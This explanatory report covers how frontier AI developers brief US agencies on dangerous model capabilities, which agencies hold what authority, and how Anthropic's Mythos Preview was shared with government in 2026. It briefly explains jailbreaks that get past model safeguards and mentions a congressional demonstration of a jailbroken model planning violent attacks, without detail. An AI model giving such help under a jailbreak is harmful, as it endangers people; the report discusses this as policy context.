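# How Frontier AI Developers Brief Governments on Dangerous Capabilities, and What Authority Governments Hold

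## What does it mean to brief a government on a dangerous AI capability?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. When one of these companies finds that a new model can do something dangerous, it may tell government officials, often before releasing the model. In the United States, these briefings are mostly voluntary. News reports tend to describe all such dealings as the government "working with" the company, which makes it hard to tell whether an agency has only heard a presentation about a model or can forbid its release.

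A dangerous capability is a model's ability to do something that could cause severe harm if someone misuses it or if people lose control of the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the three companies above, gives the usual examples in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026): help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and a model acting autonomously.

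Cyber capability has been the most important example in practice. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that proved much stronger than its predecessors at finding weaknesses in software and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic had not set out to teach it this skill, which emerged from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). On one cyber test Mythos Preview scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, the best model Anthropic then sold to the public. A developer can hardly warn officials about a skill it did not plan until it has built and tested the model.

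A model that finds software vulnerabilities can help maintainers repair them or help a hostile intelligence service exploit them. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). Because such a model is useful for both defense and attack, agencies that hear about it tend to ask for the model as well.

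Developers use safeguards to try to stop people from misusing a model's dangerous capabilities. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they add classifiers, separate programs that inspect requests or answers and block some of them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these measures. Safeguards don't remove the underlying capability, so a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one. An official at a briefing needs to know whether the company is describing what the model can do or what the public version will refuse to do, because one good jailbreak can falsify a claim about refusal.

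### Briefing, access, testing and approval

In a briefing, a developer tells officials what a model can do, without necessarily giving them the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes the practice as voluntary and often informal. It says a company might tell an agency about a new capability, an emerging threat, or early results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Some briefings are for people who will never evaluate a model. According to Washington Technology's report *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026), Anthropic briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies on May 7 and 8, 2026, on defending their systems against AI-powered attacks, and its executives briefed members of the House Homeland Security Committee later that month.

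A briefing mainly gives the government time to prepare. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) argues that governments with early warning can prepare cybersecurity and police responses, and that testers can plan their work if they know when training will end. Governments without early warning may rush to respond, and may then overreact. But officials at a briefing learn only what the developer has found and decided to tell them, and they have no way to check it.

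A briefing takes little staff time or computing power, but it can expose the developer to legal and commercial risk. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if they fear regulatory penalties, lost competitive advantage or lawsuits. It wants voluntary sharing kept separate from mandatory incident reporting, so that sharing information does not itself trigger a legal duty. The Forum has an obvious interest in this, since its members are the companies that would have to report, but its concern is reasonable. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cybersecurity, raises the opposite concern, that defenders may come to depend on what a single firm volunteers. It proposes reporting regimes for AI-enabled attacks, together with liability protection for developers that disclose. Both the Forum and the paper favor legal protection for companies that share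 information, but they differ on how far to rely on companies' willingness to do so.

Access means that an agency can use the model itself. An agency can be briefed on a model without having access to it. On April 21, 2026, Axios reported in *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends US civilian government networks, did not have Mythos Preview, citing two unnamed sources. An Anthropic official had said that the company briefed CISA on the model. More than 40 companies and organisations had the model, as did the National Security Agency, and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, was reportedly testing it.

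Access to a model lets defenders do things that a briefing does not. Organisations with access to Mythos Preview were mostly using it to search their own networks for exploitable flaws, Axios reported. But access does not guarantee use. When CISA did receive the model, around the start of June, the White House cyber office had not yet set clear parameters for using it, an unnamed official told Defense One (2026).

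Each new user also creates some risk for the developer. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in which a malicious evaluator uses a version of the model without refusals to help with a cyberattack. They think leaks by outside evaluators are unlikely and expect that precautions used in other industries, such as temporary accounts and audit trails, could contain most of the risk.

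Testing is a government body's own measurement of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. It needs access, but how much access makes a great difference to the result. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three grades:

- Black-box: testers send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
- Grey-box: testers also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.
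- White-box: testers can examine the internals fully and retrain the model to see what it is capable of.

Testers who have only the commercial product face a further problem, because its safeguards can hide the model's capabilities. Testers may record a refusal and miss a dangerous skill. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers therefore often hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards.

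A test gives the government a result that does not depend on the company's word, but testing still requires the company's cooperation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access to frontier models remains at the developer's discretion and has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch. It counts the testing by CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, among the deeper examples. Even so, Charnock and colleagues note that the British institute and the research organisation Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer tests catch more, but they take up the developer's staff and can conflict with its release schedule. The developer also risks a result it does not like.

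Under an approval regime, an agency can refuse to let a developer release a model. The developer must wait for the agency's agreement, so it gives up control over the release date and possibly over whether the model is released. A tester without legal power who finds something alarming can only tell the company and perhaps other agencies. People easily mistake testing for approval because both involve a government office examining a model before release. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries on their ability to manage AI risk, treats the two separately, so a country can reach the top tier for testing without requiring approval. It also checks separately whether an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted a system since 2024. This check is useful because an agency may hold a power for years without using it.

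### Formal authority and informal pressure

Formal authority is a government body's legal power to require, forbid or penalise something. Approval requires this authority, but companies may provide briefings, access and testing either voluntarily or because the law requires them to. To understand a particular arrangement, one has to know both what the government receives and whether it could have compelled the company to provide it.

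Governments have plenty of influence over developers even where they cannot compel them. One source is their purchasing power. The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that agencies buy only from developers of large language models who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". A developer may ignore that condition and lose the customer. Public commitments also give governments influence, because a company that has made a promise at the White House will find it awkward to break. A government can also signal that legislation is coming, which may make cooperation look like the easier option.

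The line between legal authority and pressure is not always clear. Early in 2026 Anthropic declined to lift its restrictions on Pentagon use of its tools for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets agencies exclude a supplier from government contracts, and the White House ordered all federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products, Nextgov/FCW reported. These were formal acts with legal effect, and Anthropic challenged them in court. They controlled only what the government buys, but they also put pressure on Anthropic to change what it permits its models to do.

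Informal pressure is fast because it needs no statute or published rule. But it leaves little that a court could review or the next company could follow.

### What bound developers from 2023 to 2025

On July 21, 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made public promises at the White House. The White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), said they would test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and share information on AI risks with governments. The full text, which OpenAI reproduced in *Moving AI governance forward*, is looser. Companies would "work toward" sharing information about "dangerous or emergent capabilities", chiefly by joining a forum for doing so, and would engage with governments "as appropriate". The promises about particular models covered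 only those more powerful overall than any then on the market. A White House version of September 2023, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, kept the "work toward" wording.

None of this was legally binding. The text named no agency that had to receive a briefing and set no deadline or penalty. But the companies openly faced the threat of regulation, because the White House announced in the same fact sheet that an executive order was coming and that the administration would pursue legislation. Information also went from the government to the companies at this time. According to *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by the research organisation GovAI, White House adviser Anne Neuberger said that the government had given leading AI companies cybersecurity briefings.

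On October 30, 2023, Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that performed well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, including automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. The companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and the results of their red-team tests.

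Since nobody can measure the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet, the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until Commerce set its own conditions, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which is a hundred trillion trillion. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data the line was 10^23, a thousand times lower. (The executive order of June 2, 2026 uses a classified threshold of cyber capability instead.)

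This did bind companies, because the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on keeping American industry able to supply the national defence, lets the president obtain information from them by "regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024 to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed in the Federal Register (2024) to make the survey a regular reporting requirement. Each quarter, companies would notify BIS of any training runs they planned for the next six months that exceeded the threshold, and would then have 30 days to answer its questions.

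The duty was still narrow. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters, and said the computing threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use". The order in effect created a compulsory briefing, but its reporting section did not require companies to hand over models for government testing or give Commerce the power to stop a release.

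On August 29, 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within the Commerce Department, announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to their major new models before and after public release. The institute would also suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reported that they came amid a growing push for regulation, including a controversial bill in California. Tech Policy Press's *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* questioned how much the companies would share, since a comparable British arrangement from 2023 had produced mixed results. By late 2024, the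 government had a legal right to reports about the largest models, but its access to the models themselves depended on voluntary agreements.

The government lost its legal right to the reports first. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through a new order, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). This ended the instruction to collect the reports but did not change the Defense Production Act. The administration's AI Action Plan later said the Biden order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

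On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the government's testing body, the AI Safety Institute, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (Department of Commerce, 2025). Lutnick complained that national security had been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations", but the body's tasks changed less than the rhetoric. According to the statement, CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, and serve as industry's main point of contact in government. Neither the renaming nor the Action Plan a month later placed any duty on developers. The plan described the decision whether and how to release a model, open or closed, as "fundamentally up to the developer".

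## Which US agencies deal with frontier developers?

No single US agency is responsible for frontier AI models. Formally, CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in government. But Anthropic briefed both CISA and CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), on Mythos Preview. The Treasury Department also sought access to the model. Sean Cairncross, then head of the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), led the administration's response, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*.

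The table lists the main bodies. Its last column shows what each can require of a developer, though several of them cannot require anything.

| Body | Mission | What it receives from developers | What it can test | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, part of NIST in the Commerce Department | Measure what AI systems can do and how secure they are; support voluntary standards | Briefings and pre-release access, by agreement | Cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, and safeguards, in unclassified evaluations | Nothing |
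| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in Commerce | Run export controls | Licence applications; in 2024, also answers to a mandatory survey | Has no testing role comparable to CAISI's | Export licences, with penalties for violations |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Collect foreign signals intelligence; protect national security systems | Access to models, including Mythos Preview | Cyber capability, against a classified benchmark | Nothing under the order of June 2, 2026, whose framework is voluntary |
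| CISA | Defend civilian government networks; help protect critical infrastructure | Briefings; later, Mythos Preview | Helps develop the classified benchmark | Security fixes by civilian agencies, but nothing from developers as such |
| ONCD | Coordinate cyber policy for the president | Calls and meetings with executives | Nothing itself | Nothing |
| Treasury Department | Manage federal finances; help protect the financial sector | Sought access to Mythos Preview | Helps develop the classified benchmark | Financial sanctions, mainly against foreign targets |
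| Department of War | Run the armed forces | Models and services under contract | Systems it buys or fields | Contract terms; it can also exclude a supplier |
| Energy Department's nuclear laboratories | Design and maintain nuclear weapons; conduct research | Work with AI companies on supercomputing | Can contribute to CAISI's evaluations | No power specific to AI models |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), in the White House | Advise the president on science and technology | Policy discussions | Nothing itself | Nothing |
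| Congressional committees | Write bills and oversee agencies | Briefings and testimony | Nothing | Documents and testimony, by subpoena |

### The security agencies, the White House and Congress

CISA would normally lead the work on how a model like Mythos Preview could help operators of critical infrastructure, Axios reported. Water systems and gas suppliers often have old equipment and few security staff, and the government usually acts as go-between for them and the big technology vendors. By April 2026, however, the administration had cut CISA's funding and staff and proposed further cuts, and its nominee to run the agency had been waiting in the Senate for more than a year. CISA then received Mythos Preview later than several other bodies. In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, security chief of the software company Palantir, to lead the agency.

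The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, concluded in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that the "gutting of agencies" undermines trust in the administration's capacity to oversee AI risks. Anthropic could brief CISA in an afternoon, for example, but the agency needs staff to pass useful advice on to thousands of utilities.

The executive order of June 2, 2026 directs CISA, together with the Treasury and the NSA, to develop a classified benchmark for a model's cyber capability and to set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to a letter from Republican Senator Ted Budd, which his office published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The NSA applies the benchmark, and a participating developer can ask in advance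 whether a model it is still building is likely to count as covered, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. This gives the NSA a large say over what the government considers dangerous, but no veto, because developers join the framework voluntarily.

The Treasury has a practical interest in frontier AI, though it looks like the odd one out among these three agencies. It works with banks on cybersecurity, and banks are an obvious target for anyone with a strong hacking model. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, has also had influence that depends little on the department's legal powers. After the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in 2026, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed Commerce to work with the company on reopening access, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

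The Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, deals with developers mainly as a customer. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum directing defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to adapt commercial and open-source technology for their missions. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), they must also ensure that the systems they field are "robust, steerable, controllable". That calls for testing the systems as a buyer would, but not necessarily for testing what a criminal could do with the same model.

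In November the department renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The office works to get AI tools to troops quickly, and its existing programmes and partnerships continue under the new name, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The department's leverage over a developer comes from contracts and from the supply-chain risk designation that it used against Anthropic.

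The Energy Department's laboratories have the weapons expertise needed to judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear device is dangerous or only sounds dangerous. Much of that knowledge is classified, whereas CAISI leads unclassified evaluations. CAISI is supposed to work with Energy and other departments to develop evaluation methods and conduct evaluations. Energy's best-known AI programme, the Genesis Mission, is meant to speed up research by combining the laboratories' supercomputers and datasets, according to CIO Dive. A developer's participation in it is little evidence that anyone has examined its models for dangerous capabilities.

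ONCD and OSTP are White House offices that coordinate policy but do not run testing laboratories or issue licenses. Their influence comes from access to the president and their ability to bring agencies and companies together. Jake Braun, a former deputy national cyber director, told Axios that "engagement for engagement's sake is usually a huge waste of time" without agencies such as CISA and NIST to turn meetings into policy.

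Congressional committees can call executives to testify and can subpoena documents if they refuse. Committees also draft legislation, and the House Science Committee has worked on a bill about CAISI. A committee can embarrass a developer but can't halt a release, which would take a new law or an agency willing to use a power it already has.

### Why CAISI and BIS differ

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) are both part of the Commerce Department under Secretary Howard Lutnick. A developer can decline to work with CAISI but cannot lawfully ignore BIS, because Congress has given the two agencies different authority.

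NIST is a measurement institute whose scientists develop reliable ways to measure things and help industry write standards, which companies generally adopt by choice. CAISI works the same way, and its mission page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still describes its agreements with developers as voluntary. Congress has not written the centre's responsibilities into law, and Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier developers is legally required to listen to the centre.

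BIS administers export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can require a company to get a licence before sending controlled technology abroad or giving it to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as a "deemed export". A company that does either without a required licence risks fines, and its staff can face prison.

BIS's export control power is strong but an awkward fit for AI safety, because it depends on a transfer to a foreign country or person and so doesn't work as a general licence to release a model at home. BIS also doesn't have to wait for CAISI's test results. When Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, CAISI was only peripherally involved, according to Transformer. Its director was reportedly briefed on the models' technical capabilities, and his staff seem to have tested the technology days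 before it went offline, but their work apparently had little effect on the decision. Transformer attributes the decision to a contest among people with influence over the president, including Wiles, Bessent, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

CAISI can test a model without the developer's consent if anyone can download its weights, but it has to ask the developer before testing an unreleased American model. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI finished assessing it on July 8. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. It also found that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing software exploits.

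### CAISI in 2026

In April, the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director of CAISI and dropped him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still going through onboarding at the time, and that a department official thanked him for being willing to serve but said Commerce had decided to go another way. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in four days into Burns's tenure, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. That explanation fits the timing, since the administration and Anthropic were then in court, but Commerce has not given it as the reason.

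The replacement, Chris Fall, had a more conventional government background. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during the first Trump administration and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. In May, Fall announced that CAISI was expanding its collaborations with industry, which would help it "scale our work in the public interest at a critical moment", as quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The same month, the Commerce Department removed a section about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, Transformer reported.

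Chris Fall directed CAISI for about three months. Commerce confirmed his resignation on July 20, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director. CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

In June, between Fall's appointment and departure, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while they implemented the June 2 order. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed it. There may be a security reason for such a pause, since a detailed report on what a model can attack might help attackers, and the order was setting up a classified process. But without public reports, outsiders cannot check whether the government tested a model well or whether anyone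 acted on the result.

Senator Budd objected on June 30, arguing that open findings help the whole research field and that CAISI, through its work on Chinese models, had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's. In August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By then OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had also urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

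CAISI still publishes, so the claim in that November investigation that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out on July 17, about a month after the reported order to pause. NIST has since listed work with the British AI Security Institute, guidance on handling incidents during AI training, a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, and an item on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. It is unclear how much CAISI is allowed to say about unreleased American models, the subject on which the public has the fewest other sources.

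Transformer noted in July that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credited Britain's AI Security Institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found some and reported them privately, so the comparison is a poor measure of its skill. Transformer says many people consider CAISI's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research on language models at OpenAI.

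Limited funding is a clearer problem for CAISI, which receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News. Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million because it included half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. By that count, the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

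A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its role into law. Some lawmakers wanted more funding, but a House rule on spending ceilings blocked their amendments. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. Writing CAISI's role into law might matter more than the money, because it would make it harder for a later administration to remove the centre or quietly change its job. The smaller bill would mainly let CAISI continue its current work, but it would also commission a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority.

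In the autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following an executive order of September 29, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported that the president prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and that the order directed the executive branch to adopt the phrase. The renaming gave the centre no new power, and its main tasks stayed much as Lutnick had set them out in June 2025, with "SI" replacing "AI".

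### Reporting to the White House

The change in CAISI's reporting line could matter more than its change of name. On October 12 The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, to report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP. Lutnick had invited the pair to co-manage the centre six months earlier, according to a senior Commerce official. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. These details come from *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), Reuters' summary of The Information's story. Reuters couldn't immediately reach either side for comment.

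Senator Budd wanted a Commerce Department centre to resume publishing, and wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about it. His letter supports the idea that the shift began earlier.

The Associated Press reported in November that, according to two former government officials, CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about the centre. CAISI remains part of NIST, but its staff seem to answer to that office as well, though no published document defines its role.

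Critics see a loss of independence and worry that political appointees could tone down findings on cyberattacks or biological weapons to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope is that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts will carry out policy in the public's interest. Others think that working closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more funding.

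There is a serious case for prominence, because CAISI's old position in NIST gave it little influence. An evaluator whose results reach the people deciding about a model may do more good than one who publishes a careful report after they have decided. But the critics have more evidence so far. According to the accounts above, the White House had already helped remove one director, and the administration had restricted CAISI's reports, while the centre formally answered to Commerce. The promised benefits have mostly not yet appeared. White House support can help CAISI ask for a larger budget, but only Congress can appropriate the money.

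### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its other members include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

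The Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal AI policy with the stated aim of keeping the United States in the lead. It is also supposed to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Trump announced it days after AI executives had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it can't order a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. Several members hold powers in their own jobs, though. Ferguson chairs a consumer protection regulator and Michael helps direct military technology, and developers will keep that in mind when either makes a request.

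On November 23, news broke that Clayton would also temporarily lead ONCD while Kirsten Davies, the nominee for national cyber director, seeks Senate confirmation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). As director of national intelligence, Clayton already oversees the intelligence community, which includes the NSA. If the October plan for CAISI still holds, some senior CAISI officials now report to him as well.

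## What happened when Anthropic briefed Washington on Mythos Preview?

Anthropic's warnings about Claude Mythos Preview left a fuller public record than any other briefing by a frontier developer. Much of that record comes from unnamed officials talking to reporters, so it is clearer about who got the model and when than about what Anthropic told them.

### The announcement of April 7

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. It was giving the model to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and mentioned more than 40 other organisations. The company offered them up to $100 million in usage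 credits.

Some of the flaws had survived for decades. The model found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. It also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control. The maintainers had already fixed these flaws. For many that were still unfixed, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that the company can later use to prove what it knew without revealing it now.

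Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for such dangers, expected other companies to release comparable models in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, which gave defenders roughly that long to prepare. Graham also said that Anthropic had never formally planned to release this version widely, so the company gave up less by withholding it than it might seem.

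An Anthropic official told Axios the company had been briefing CISA, the Commerce Department and "a broader array of actors" on the model's risks and benefits. The official would not say whether these actors included the Pentagon, with which Anthropic was in dispute. According to Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws*, a company official said the briefings had covered offensive and defensive uses, and that bringing the government in early was "a priority from the start".

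It is hard to say how early Anthropic briefed the agencies, because both accounts come from the company and neither gives a date. Anthropic's announcement mentioned only "ongoing discussions" with US officials and named no agency. Many of the partners had been using the model for several weeks by April 7, so some companies may have been repairing their software with Mythos Preview before the agencies had heard of it.

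The agencies also had different reasons to care, since CISA's job is defence while intelligence agencies collect software flaws for their own operations. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, told Defense One to expect a "real equity conversation", an argument over whether to exploit a newly found flaw or have it fixed. A flaw that the United States exploits in an adversary's network may well exist in American infrastructure too.

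### Agencies ask for the model

Agencies soon asked whether they could use Mythos Preview. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reports that the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and operate, replied by email that it was looking into the matter. The Energy and Treasury departments help protect the power grid and the financial system, and the model could help them learn where companies were vulnerable.

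One administration official agreed that the government should evaluate every frontier model, but accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and of using Mythos to "find friendly ears in the government". The suspicion is reasonable, because a briefing about a model's dangerous capabilities also advertises the model.

By April 21 the NSA was using the model and CAISI was reportedly testing it, while CISA had been left out. The NSA is part of the department that had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the designation evidently did not prevent access. Axios could not establish whether turmoil at CISA explained its delay in getting access. The agency had lost more than a third of its workforce, the president had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like".

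Anthropic chose which companies received Mythos Preview, but the White House also had to agree to access for civilian agencies. Sean Cairncross of ONCD was among the officials negotiating broader civilian access. The public record doesn't show which side delayed CISA's access.

### What Congress and California learned

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reported on April 28 that the two companies had given separate classified briefings to House Homeland Security Committee staff on April 23. They discussed what the new models meant for critical infrastructure, and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an "industrial scale". OpenAI, which was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers, said it had also briefed other House and Senate committees and the White House that week. Anthropic described its session as part of its regular briefings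 to congressional staff.

The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, said that such meetings helped Congress ask "the right questions". Members reacted more sharply to another briefing around the same time, which showed how someone could use a jailbroken model to plan a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger called it "very scary" and wanted guardrails. Representative Andy Ogles said that most of the material was easy to obtain and that Congress was "light years behind". Only the jailbreak demonstration led members to call publicly for rules, but the companies' briefings may still have had an effect, since classification limits what staff can say in public.

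Also on April 28, California's Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), which shares threat information with public bodies in the state, issued a bulletin on the model. The bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), warned that agencies might have less time to find and patch exposed systems. It advised them to start with basics such as multi-factor authentication and then, within 30 to 90 days, to patch critical flaws faster and divide their networks so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest.

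Cal-CSIC listed Anthropic's documentation, the security companies Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks, and Reuters as its sources. It listed no federal warning, and its bulletin gave the model's release date as April 14, a week after the actual date. California seems to have put its warning together from public material, though federal officials may have told the state something privately. The advice was sensible and mostly standard. But a state agency could not learn from public documents whether Mythos Preview had found an unpatched flaw in software the agency was running.

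Cal-CSIC also relayed reports that three people had gained unauthorised access to the model through a third-party vendor's systems. Anthropic said that it had revoked the access and knew of no other such problem. The intruders got access to Mythos Preview weeks before the country's civilian cyber defence agency did. Every added recipient brings this risk of a breach, which is a fair argument for keeping the list of recipients short.

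### Wider access in June

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in the power, water, healthcare and communications sectors. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company had worked with the US government for several weeks before the expansion, but the announcement mentioned no government power over which organisations could join. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

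Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying them, reporting them to maintainers, and getting patches written and installed. CISA could have helped with this, since security teams at infrastructure companies have often relied on it to decide what to fix first.

CISA received full access in early June, about two months after Anthropic announced the model, but still had no clear guidance from ONCD. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* reports that technology leaders elsewhere in the government had also complained privately that ONCD had not properly briefed them on scanning their systems with the model. Anthropic had briefed federal chief information officers in early May, but a developer cannot decide which government systems an agency may scan or who should see the results.

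Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had similar questions. Before a hearing with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Warner asked in a letter published by his office whether the Treasury had access to the advanced cyber models and how it was coordinating with CISA, NIST and ONCD. In a June 2 statement, Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) welcomed the president's new order on voluntary testing, but Warner said it couldn't undo the years wasted on dismantling "key information sharing initiatives" and weakening CISA.

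### The tests on classified systems

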